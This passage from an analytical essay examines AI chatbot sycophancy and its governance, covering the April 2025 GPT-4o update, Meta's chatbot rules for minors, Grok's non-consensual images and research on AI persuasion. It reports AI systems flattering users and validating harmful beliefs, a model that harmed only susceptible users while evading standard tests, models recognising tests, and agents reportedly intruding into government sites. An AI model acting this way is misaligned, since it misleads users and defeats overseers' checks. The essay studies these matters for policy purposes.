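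Such cases illustrate how agreement can feed a false belief, but they can't show how common this is or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* adds a similar caution, relaying a Wall Street Journal report on deaths that followed long ChatGPT conversations. The premise is therefore well supported for small effects on many people. Large effects on a few people are plausible but have not been measured.

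### What companies gain

In Expansión's *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír?* (2026), the AI specialist Enrique Cortés-Rello objects that there is no evidence that companies designed their models to keep people hooked. He thinks the models picked up their agreeableness from human writing, because people like to please one another.

He may well be right about where the habit began. But a company can reward flattery without having designed it. If it tests several versions and keeps the one that brings the most people back, it will tend to keep a flattering version whenever flattery has that effect. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that it does, and the researchers call this a "perverse incentive", as The Indian Express' *Why AI that says ‘you’re right’ could be dangerous* reports.

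OpenAI pays attention to return visits. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, which some employees found controversial, and by April 2025 the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. The company also set a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but missed it, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). When ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI listed among its achievements that people spent four times as long on it as on the next largest AI app.

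Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the reporters that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is probably true of most visits, but a visit from someone who found a good recipe counts the same as one from someone who needs nightly reassurance.

Commercial pressure also favours accuracy. Business customers provided more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue when it published those figures, and a firm that pays for working software has little use for praise. OpenAI's advertising trial had reached an annual rate of only $100 million, while the company now takes in about $10 billion a quarter, according to Mediasat. So OpenAI has less reason to maximise attention than a social network funded by adverts, but it still has some.

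### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it in May 2024 and had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by May 2025. For each update, the company tests many small changes to post-training separately, then combines the promising ones into a single model.

The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One was the new reward signal from users' ratings. In its longer account of the episode, OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal's check on flattery only when combined. OpenAI also found that memory made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's earlier and simpler explanation, said that OpenAI had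 relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't considered enough how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

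None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one, using their ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how they used the product. The users liked the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day.

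OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. However, three employees told the reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the employees are right, OpenAI's staff had correctly identified the problem and management released the model anyway.

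OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between good measurements and a few subjective warnings. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded positively, and later called the release "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

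OpenAI then changed its review process. It promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was an expert's judgement and the user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned to let volunteers try some releases early, and promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

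### Failure and correction

The episode strongly supports the claim about commercial incentives. Users rated the more flattering model higher and returned to it more often, and the company released it for that reason. The episode also shows that a company can run an elaborate review and still miss manipulation because no test measures it.

The episode is weaker evidence of manipulation at scale. OpenAI acknowledged that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, but it published no estimate of how many people changed their minds or behaviour. Many users clearly saw through the flattery. The company's own oversight failed, but the episode reveals little about regulators, since neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions one.

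A defender of the present system could point to how quickly OpenAI corrected the mistake. Within a week of users' complaints, the company had restored the old model and published a detailed explanation. Few industries explain a design error in public that fast. Simon Willison, a software developer who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, praised the longer one, which reminded him of a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

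However, the March version that OpenAI restored as the default was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and that version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep that version's improvements in science, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. The company therefore took days to correct flattery that people were mocking online, but more than three months to replace a model whose flattery drew fewer complaints. We would expect this from the argument, because public complaints can only correct problems that the public notices.

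The later corrections were substantial. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds, according to Digital Trends. An outside study involving City University of New York and King's College London reported that GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. At the time of the withdrawal, experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix. They seem to have underestimated how far companies could reduce it, though not how much work it would take.

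The commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that a company can improve its tests and keep the incentive that made them necessary, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened its safeguards to meet the goal.

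### What overseers forbid and what they find

Existing law covers some harms that are less than severe. The FTC can act against small injuries to many people, and China's draft rules on human-like AI services would have barred manipulation without requiring significant harm. Users can also sue, and at least 13 lawsuits over harm allegedly linked to GPT-4o had reached the courts by October 2026, according to Digital Trends.

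These remedies do little against everyday flattery. The FTC's current inquiry is about young users, and the Chinese wording is vague. A lawsuit requires a plaintiff who can describe an injury. Someone who quarrelled with her sister for an extra month because a chatbot flattered her is unlikely to suspect the chatbot or hire a lawyer.

Detection has improved since 2025, when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation but didn't yet search conversations for signs of distress. They now search for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Researchers can test for general flattery from outside a company, and a journalist can attempt a rough version. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter told ChatGPT in one conversation that social media had made people happier, and it agreed "with part of that". When she claimed the opposite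 in a new conversation, it answered "Broadly, yes". It qualified both answers, and one person's test proves little, but an ordinary user would find a slight tilt toward their own view much harder to notice than a chatbot calling them a genius.

The premise should therefore be narrower. Overseers can now detect general flattery fairly well but mostly have no clear rule against it. They are still poor at detecting flattery that a model shows only to susceptible users, or influence that builds up over months.

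### Small rates and large numbers

If ChatGPT had some effect in a week on 0.1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users, a figure Altman repeated in September 2026 according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), it would affect 1.2 million people. The number that matters for judging the product is how many people it affects who would otherwise have been fine:

extra people affected = users × (rate with the product − rate without it).

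The table applies this to 1.2 billion users in a single week. All the rates are invented.

| Rate with the product | Rate without it | Extra people affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 120,000 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 1.2 million |
| 1% | 0% | 12 million |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 240,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 240,000 fewer |

In the last row, the product protects more people than it harms. An assistant might agree with some users who want to stop taking their medicine but persuade a larger number to keep taking it. The headline figure of 1.2 million would be the same in that case, so it can't show by itself whether a product does harm.

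A weekly rate also does not show whether the same people are affected each time. If they are, 1.2 million people are affected over a year. If different people are affected every week, the total is about 62 million, each affected once.

The kind of harm matters as much as the rate. In an experiment on farewell messages by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective message kept people talking for about 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. If 1.2 million people each lost 82 seconds this way, they would lose about 27,000 hours in total. If one in a thousand of them instead stopped taking a medicine they needed, 1,200 people would be in danger. Most regulators would rightly worry more about the second case, although it involves far fewer people.

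OpenAI's own estimates can't replace the invented rates, because they show how many vulnerable people a bad update could affect, not how many it has harmed. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At today's user numbers, those shares would be 840,000 and 1.8 million people. These are signs of illness and distress in people who use ChatGPT, not effects that ChatGPT caused, and any group of a billion people includes many who are unwell. The rates also come from an earlier model and include some false alarms.

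A large number of harmed users is a weak argument for banning chatbots, because any product with a billion users will harm thousands of them and help many more. It is a stronger argument against flattery, because a company can usually remove the flattery and keep the help. The fair comparison is therefore between two versions of the same assistant, and the "rate without it" in the formula should be the rate for the less flattering version. By that standard, the April 2025 update could be excused only if its other changes were valuable and OpenAI couldn't have released them separately.

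### Is the category empty?

A critic might accept all four premises and still deny that a well-governed system can manipulate users at scale, because good oversight would find the manipulation and impose constraints that stopped it. On this view, any product that manipulates millions of people has bad oversight by definition.

People use "well governed" to describe either outcomes or procedures. The critic is right if the phrase refers to outcomes, since a good outcome here means that users are in fact free of manipulation. Oversight is procedurally sound if the overseers have real authority, publish their rules, run appropriate tests, record their reasons and correct mistakes they find. Oversight can meet that standard and still fail to prevent manipulation, just as a court can follow every rule of evidence in a fair trial and still convict an innocent person.

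An auditor can also certify procedure in advance. She can confirm that a company ran its tests and that somebody had the power to stop the release, but she can't confirm that no user will be misled next year. If we reserve "well governed" for systems with good outcomes, nobody can know whether a product qualifies until its effects are clear, which may take years if the effects are slow.

The critic can answer that a procedure with no test for manipulation was never sound. This answer holds for the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI knew about sycophancy, had a written rule against it, could have built a test, and overruled the people who sensed a problem. A stricter review would probably have stopped the update, so the episode is an example of an incomplete procedure rather than a good one with a bad result.

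A better example would be an assistant that passed every test a careful overseer could be expected to run. The models that Williams and colleagues trained come close, since they gave harmful advice only to the susceptible 2% of simulated users and standard tests didn't detect it. Nobody has shown that a commercial product does this. But an overseer who relied on the published tests could have approved such a model without being careless.

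Good overseers might also know about an influence and decide to allow it. Adults can reasonably want an affectionate chatbot, and a regulator that respects their choice may accept that some of them will become too attached. OpenAI moved in this direction in October 2025, when it let customers choose a friendlier personality. That decision could be wrong even if the people who made it were governing well. Democratic governments allow gambling and alcohol, under supervision, for similar reasons.

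Some well-governed systems can manipulate users at scale, but fewer than the slogan suggests. They include products whose manipulation current tests can't detect and products whose influence overseers have chosen to tolerate. Many alarming cases don't qualify because their oversight had obvious gaps. If good oversight would impose interface constraints, as the critic argues, then having overseers is no argument against those constraints, though supporters of the critic's point may not intend that conclusion.

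### Social media under supervision

Social media companies have a longer record of holding people's attention by questionable means while authorities were watching. The EU's Digital Services Act had applied to the largest platforms for almost three years before the European Commission reached its preliminary view against Facebook and Instagram, which the companies can still contest. During that time, hundreds of millions of Europeans used infinite scrolling and autoplay, even though the law already gave the Commission the power to inspect and fine the platforms.

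Belli describes a similar case in privacy. Europe adopted strong data protection rules that could have weakened advertising based on tracking people, yet he finds that this business still thrives. In both cases, the law came after the companies had built their products around attention and personal data, so regulators had to change a profitable design that people already used every day.

Chatbots have spread even faster than social platforms. Belli notes that ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, while TikTok needed about nine months and Instagram two and a half years. Sanders and Schneier argue that AI companies have every incentive to follow the social platforms' path. Chatbots may also have better information about their users, because someone may tell a chatbot that she is lonely, while a social network has to guess it from her clicks.

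The comparison fails in some important respects. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, and if they left they would lose something no competitor can provide. A person who dislikes ChatGPT's tone can easily switch to a rival assistant, which gives chatbot companies a stronger reason to respond to complaints, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Switching gets harder as assistants store more about their users, so Sanders and Schneier want people to be able to take that information with them.

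Chatbot makers will also find it harder than social networks to blame somebody else for their content, because a chatbot composes its own sentences. A social network mostly arranges posts that other people wrote, and American law has largely shielded it from responsibility for them. In a case that Sanders and Schneier cite, Air Canada had to honour a promise about a fare that its customer service chatbot made to a passenger. The lawsuits over GPT-4o will test whether courts extend that responsibility to years of bad advice and praise.

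## What fails when oversight or capability progress is neglected

A company can pass every inspection and still manipulate people if nobody has limited how its product may treat them. Sometimes a company does limit its chatbot's behaviour, but no outside body can stop it from loosening the limits. Whether the limits last then depends on what the company wants and who happens to be watching, as episodes at Meta, X and OpenAI illustrate.

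### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages, defined which chatbot replies its staff and contractors should treat as acceptable on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters obtained the document in August 2025. The rules barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable but permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

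Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. The company therefore had a review process, but all the reviewers worked for Meta, and the public didn't know what they had approved.

Some employees had objected to related products much earlier. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit against Meta. In January 2024, the head of child safety policy wrote that he couldn't defend letting adults create romantic companions that posed as minors. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's managers had refused, citing a decision by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg.

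The messages in the state's filing against Meta indicate that safety staff could raise concerns but had no power to act on them. As the plaintiff, the state picks the documents that help its case, and Meta calls its account inaccurate. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages, and in one a colleague reports that he wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers.

Outside pressure achieved more. After Reuters sent its questions, Meta deleted the passages on romantic role-play with children and called them errors. It kept other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the new version, so outsiders couldn't check the correction. The Office of Senator Hawley's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025) announced a Senate investigation the day after the story appeared. Reuters' *Meta to add new AI safeguards after teen safety concerns* (2025) reports that two weeks later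 Meta was training its systems not to flirt with minors or discuss self-harm with them, and had temporarily restricted which characters minors could use.

In October 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' chats with AI characters. This came 19 months after the employee's message about parental controls. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters until it had built a new version. After the Reuters story, Senator Markey's office had published a letter repeating a request he first made in 2023, to keep minors away from Meta's chatbots altogether. The suspension came more than two years after that first request and left Meta's general assistant available to teenagers.

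Parents can now see which topics a teenager has raised with Meta's AI assistant over the past seven days, but not the conversations. Meta extended this feature to its separate AI app in October 2026, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). Withholding the conversations protects some of the teenager's privacy, but it makes the feature better suited to supervising the child than to supervising the chatbot. A parent can learn that her son asked about loneliness without learning whether the chatbot comforted him or flirted with him.

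Meta's social media apps now face stronger outside checks. In August 2026, the company settled a child safety case with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s on Facebook and Instagram, and a block on both apps between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor will test compliance every year for five years and report to the states. The auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources", according to Texas Public Radio's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

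A court still has to approve the agreement. If it does, Meta would have to keep most of these terms for ten years, and the time limit and night block for at least five. Meta's list of protections doesn't mention AI characters, so unless another rule applies, the company can decide when teenagers get the characters back and how the characters behave.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of his social network X can ask it in public posts to create or edit pictures. Around New Year 2026, many people used it to undress others, including children, in photographs without their consent.

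Musk said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, because its operating principle was to obey the law of each country. But according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the image tool appears to have lacked safeguards that competing products had against undressed images. The firm adds that the surge in these images reportedly followed the launch of a "spicy mode", and that researchers cited by Bloomberg estimated up to 6,700 an hour.

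Outsiders could easily see the failure because Grok posted its pictures publicly. Researchers could not have counted pictures made in private chats. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, published between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Musk seemed to blame "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts, but that is a poor explanation for something so common.

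X changed the tool quickly once governments became involved. It first restricted image generation to paying subscribers. According to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*, the British prime minister's office complained that this merely turned unlawful images into "a premium service" and said the restriction proved that X could move fast when it wanted to. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.

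Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept its investigation open. If it finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

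X said its new constraint would block such images only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Newswav. The block therefore did not protect women in countries without such a law, although the software to do so already existed. Even where the block applied, it was unreliable at first. Taylor Wessing cites reports that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January.

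Musk called the British threats "any excuse for censorship". His objection has some force against blocking all of X, since most of its users had nothing to do with the images, but much less against a limit on undressing real people in images without their consent.

Three weeks later, Ofcom published a statement on the limits of the UK's Online Safety Act for AI chatbots. The Act mainly covers services where people share content with one another, so it may not cover a chatbot that talks to one person in private. Ofcom could act against Grok partly because Grok worked inside a social network, but that basis for action is of little help with harm that happens entirely within a private conversation.

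### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's customers pushed in the opposite direction. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. GPT-5 flattered people less, so the switch worked as an interface constraint, though OpenAI had several reasons for making it.

Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". On the Sunday after the launch, Sam Altman said GPT-4o would return. He admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people cared about what they liked in the model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports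 that the model was available again by the Tuesday.

The constraint lasted less than a week. OpenAI alone decided to impose and lift it, without needing a regulator's approval. Outside pressure worked very well, but it came from people who wanted the constraint gone. Users also complain when a company takes flattery away, so their complaints may not protect them.

There was a good case for bringing GPT-4o back. People had built routines around it, and some said they relied on it for emotional support, so removing it overnight may have hurt the users OpenAI had most reason to worry about. A slower withdrawal would have been kinder. But OpenAI restored the model to customers who paid, and payment doesn't distinguish a novelist who likes a flattering chatbot's style from someone whose delusions it confirms. X had also used a subscription as its first safeguard, and paying did not make either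 product safer.

Altman promised plenty of notice if GPT-4o ever left again, and OpenAI considered a "warmer" personality for GPT-5, according to VentureBeat. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users about two weeks. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could still mean several hundred thousand people, but they no longer mattered enough commercially for OpenAI to keep the model.

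An independent overseer might have made the same decisions in a different order. It could have required a gradual withdrawal in August, with help for people attached to the model, and then held OpenAI to the withdrawal date.

### When persuasion helps

Some of the most useful conversations people have with AI are attempts to change their minds. People would therefore lose a lot if legislators responded to these cases by forbidding chatbots from influencing anyone at all.

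In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapy conversations written with the help of clinicians. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks, while the others joined a waiting list. Among people who used the chatbot, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% and anxiety symptoms by 31%, while the waiting group improved much less.

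The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is a weak control because people who know they are waiting for treatment may put off getting better. It doesn't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist. Clinicians also supervised the conversations and could step in, which no ordinary chatbot company does for millions of people. Still, Therabot had learned from examples of good therapy, unlike the harmful chatbot therapist that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval.

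Therapy of this kind involves a lot of persuasion. A depressed man may believe everybody at work despises him, and the therapist tries to get him to examine that belief and give it up. A rule against changing users' beliefs would prevent the chatbot from helping him do this, though it could still sympathise with him.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. A professional fact-checker rated all but one of 128 sampled claims from the model as true.

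This effect lasted much better than the political opinion changes that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Perhaps a specific answer to someone's own evidence is harder to forget than a general argument about housing policy. The participants had volunteered for a study and were willing to talk, so the result may not extend to people who would never start such a conversation.

In a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the model's instructions to find out why the conversations worked. The conversations remained effective under most variations, but the effect disappeared when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues also found in 2025 that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The facts seem to have mattered more than any special trust in machines.

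In a 2026 follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The standard version had nearly the same effect. Participants also rated the model more highly when it argued for the theory.

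Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs.

Suppose a regulator must choose between limiting all persuasion and requiring accuracy. In the debating experiment, short and slow replies cut the AI's effect by about 30%, from about 14 percentage points to about 10. If the same limits weakened the conspiracy conversations in proportion, the reduction in belief would shrink from 20% to 14%. Nobody has tested this, but it seems likely, since both kinds of conversation depend on facts. The limits would presumably weaken false arguments by a similar amount, whereas an accuracy requirement mostly weakens only the false ones.

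Requiring accuracy isn't enough, because a chatbot can mislead someone with carefully selected facts, and the requirement is hard to enforce on a model that makes dozens of claims in a conversation. But it is a better starting point than limiting persuasion in general, which would apply equally to a cult recruiter and to a chatbot that talks someone out of joining.

### Better models for inspectors

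Overseers also use AI. Anthropic's researchers had models read the 1.5 million conversations in their study of disempowerment. At five minutes each, a person would need 125,000 hours to read them, or nearly 70 years of full-time work. With a smaller sample, the researchers would have found very few of the severe cases.

The quality of these readers matters as much as their speed. A more capable model might catch more of the subtle steering that Williams and colleagues' AI judge often missed. If development stopped, inspectors would have to keep using today's readers despite their errors.

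However, progress may also make the assistant under inspection better at targeting flattery and recognising tests. Whether inspectors gain overall depends on their access to models and transcripts. If a company trains its next assistant on a powerful new model while the regulator has to use a cheaper one from two years ago, progress probably leaves the regulator worse off. If the regulator gets the new model first, along with the transcripts it needs, progress could help it a great deal.

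### Bans and where users go

Italy's data protection authority took a much blunter measure than any limit on persuasion. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing a data leak and the lack of an age check, among other things. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a request for users to confirm their age.

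David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the ban affected programmers who published code on GitHub. Their first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for getting around internet blocks increased at the same time, which suggests that many people bypassed the ban.

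Their later analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and reports more mixed effects. When ChatGPT was banned, experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The ban gave the authority leverage, since OpenAI made its changes within weeks.

Parents sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, over harm to their children, including the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. In October 2025, the company announced its own ban on open-ended chats for users under 18, starting on 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and gradually reduced the allowance. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

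The restriction removed the feature parents had complained about, but it also blocked harmless conversations, such as practising Spanish with an imaginary shopkeeper. Ambrose objects to bans on chatbots for minors because they cut children off from the benefits along with the risks. She would have parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and have apps and websites with age-restricted content check for that mark. This would avoid asking every user for proof of age, but it would not protect children whose parents never mark the device.

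Good public data is lacking on the most important question, which is whether those teenagers stopped using companion chatbots or found another one. Meta claims that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another", but it had a commercial reason to say so because it was urging TikTok and YouTube to accept the same limits.

It is possible to work out how much switching would cancel the benefit. Let *s* be the share of restricted users who move to another app, *h₁* the rate of harm on the old app and *h₂* the rate on the new one. Assuming that those who move use the new app as much as the old one, the restriction reduces harm only if

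s × h₂ < h₁.

In De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewell messages, 26.5% of Character.ai's replies were manipulative, compared with 59% of PolyBuzz's. If all the users who switched went to PolyBuzz, fewer than 45% could switch before the restriction stopped reducing the number of manipulative goodbyes (26.5 ÷ 59). If they all went to Flourish, where the audit found none, the number would fall however many switched. These figures only illustrate the problem, because goodbyes are only one kind of harm and the audit didn't study teenagers.

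The Meta settlement partly addresses this problem. If YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms, Meta's default daily limit will drop from two hours to one, its night block will grow longer, and Meta will pay more. Texas Public Radio describes this as an apparent attempt to reduce Meta's competitive disadvantage if the others refuse. The arrangement gives teenagers fewer alternative platforms, but it also lets Meta keep a weaker limit for as long as its competitors refuse.

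### Restraint as a choice

Some people don't consider slower capability progress a form of neglect. They think a developer who holds back a more powerful system because nobody can yet control it is being prudent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, treats the ability to restrain capabilities as part of what a society needs to handle AI safely.

Much of the evidence on beneficial persuasion supports those who would stop building larger models. Costello and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, to talk people out of conspiracy theories. A society that stopped building larger models could still offer such conversations to everyone, and could use the extra time to run trials with longer follow-ups. It would lose only the improvements future models could bring, which are much harder to estimate.

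The two sides also disagree about how much harm delay does. If a therapy chatbot arrives two years late, the people who would have used it go without, and for some of them later help won't make up for that. But once millions of users have formed a harmful dependence on a chatbot, the company can't undo it. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much better the next model is and how likely it is to do serious damage.

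A delay can reasonably be called restraint when the developer can name the danger, say what would end the delay, and keep track of what people lose while they wait. It is neglect when nobody keeps track of that loss. The Italian authority's order was closer to restraint than its critics allow, because OpenAI could restore the service by making specific changes. A permanent rule that no chatbot may try to change anyone's mind would be closer to neglect.

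### The three omissions compared

| What is missing | Typical failure | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface constraints | A product passes its audits while flattering or pressuring its users | Ratings and return visits rise, but nobody checks how users' decisions turn out | Test for flattery and pressure before release, and keep sponsors out of the model's instructions |
| Institutional oversight | The company weakens or drops a limit when it becomes inconvenient | Managers overrule safety staff, or change a rule only after a journalist calls | An outside auditor with access to records, who reports to a body that can order changes |
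| Capability progress | People lose useful help, and inspectors work with poor tools | Users get around a restriction or switch to a worse product | Limits aimed at a specific harm, a stated condition for lifting any pause, and capable models for inspectors |

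## Can the three aims be combined?

A company that neglects one of the three aims does recognisable damage, but it might have no choice. If all three couldn't be achieved together, every company would have to give one up, and critics could only argue about which. Economics has a well-known example of goals that can't be combined, and it is a useful standard for judging claims that other goals are incompatible.

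### What a trilemma requires

A government might want a fixed exchange rate, free movement of money across its borders, and interest rates that suit its own economy, but it can have only two of the three at once. Suppose it fixes its currency to the dollar, lets money move freely, and then cuts interest rates below American ones to fight a recession. Investors sell the currency and buy dollars to earn the higher rate. The central bank has to keep buying its own currency with dollars to hold the exchange rate, and it will run out of them unless it raises rates. To keep the low rates, the government must either let the currency fall or stop investors from moving their money.

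This is a trilemma because a mechanism rules out the third goal whenever any two are achieved. Three goals that are merely hard to achieve together don't form a trilemma. For example, a family that wants a large flat, a short commute and a low rent will probably have to compromise, but with luck it could get all three.

The political philosopher Mathias Risse argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that AI regulation serves human rights only if the regulator can enforce its rules, has leading AI developers within its jurisdiction, and is committed to rights that neither the state nor the market can override. He thinks China lacks this commitment, the United States governs too weakly, and the European Union builds few of the systems it regulates.

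Risse concedes that a government could in principle meet all three conditions. He keeps the word "trilemma" because the three regimes are fairly stable and other countries have to position themselves among them. That is difficult for those countries, but enforcing rules and respecting rights do not prevent Europe from having a large AI company.

Some writers on AI safety conjecture that a system can excel at only two of generality (competence in many subjects), agency (pursuing goals through its own actions) and alignment (doing what people want). This conjecture comes closer to the economists' standard. Developers can keep a general system safe by restricting it to answering questions, or keep an agent safe by confining it to a narrow job such as driving. They don't yet know how to build a general system that can be trusted to act by itself.

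This version at least gives a reason for each exclusion. But the reason is a gap in current knowledge that better training methods might close, whereas better central banking would not remove the exchange-rate trilemma. Recent events are consistent with the conjecture but don't prove it. Companies now sell general assistants that act without a prompt, and UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* relays reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into American and Australian government websites.

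Capability progress, institutional oversight and interface constraints can be combined, because no two of them rule out the third. A company that trains larger models and lets inspectors examine them can still cap the length of replies, since a cap doesn't require changing the model. A company with capable models and strict interface limits can open its records to an auditor without giving up either. Inspections and limits may delay a better model, but they don't make it impossible.

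Capability and oversight may conflict more deeply, since some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. But that wouldn't make the three aims a trilemma. In a trilemma, giving up any one aim makes the other two possible, and dropping the constraints on user interaction wouldn't resolve the conflict between capability and oversight.

### Staff, time and users

The aims compete for resources. When Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, it moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In its share prospectus, the company had warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, as the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New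 Ticker* points out.

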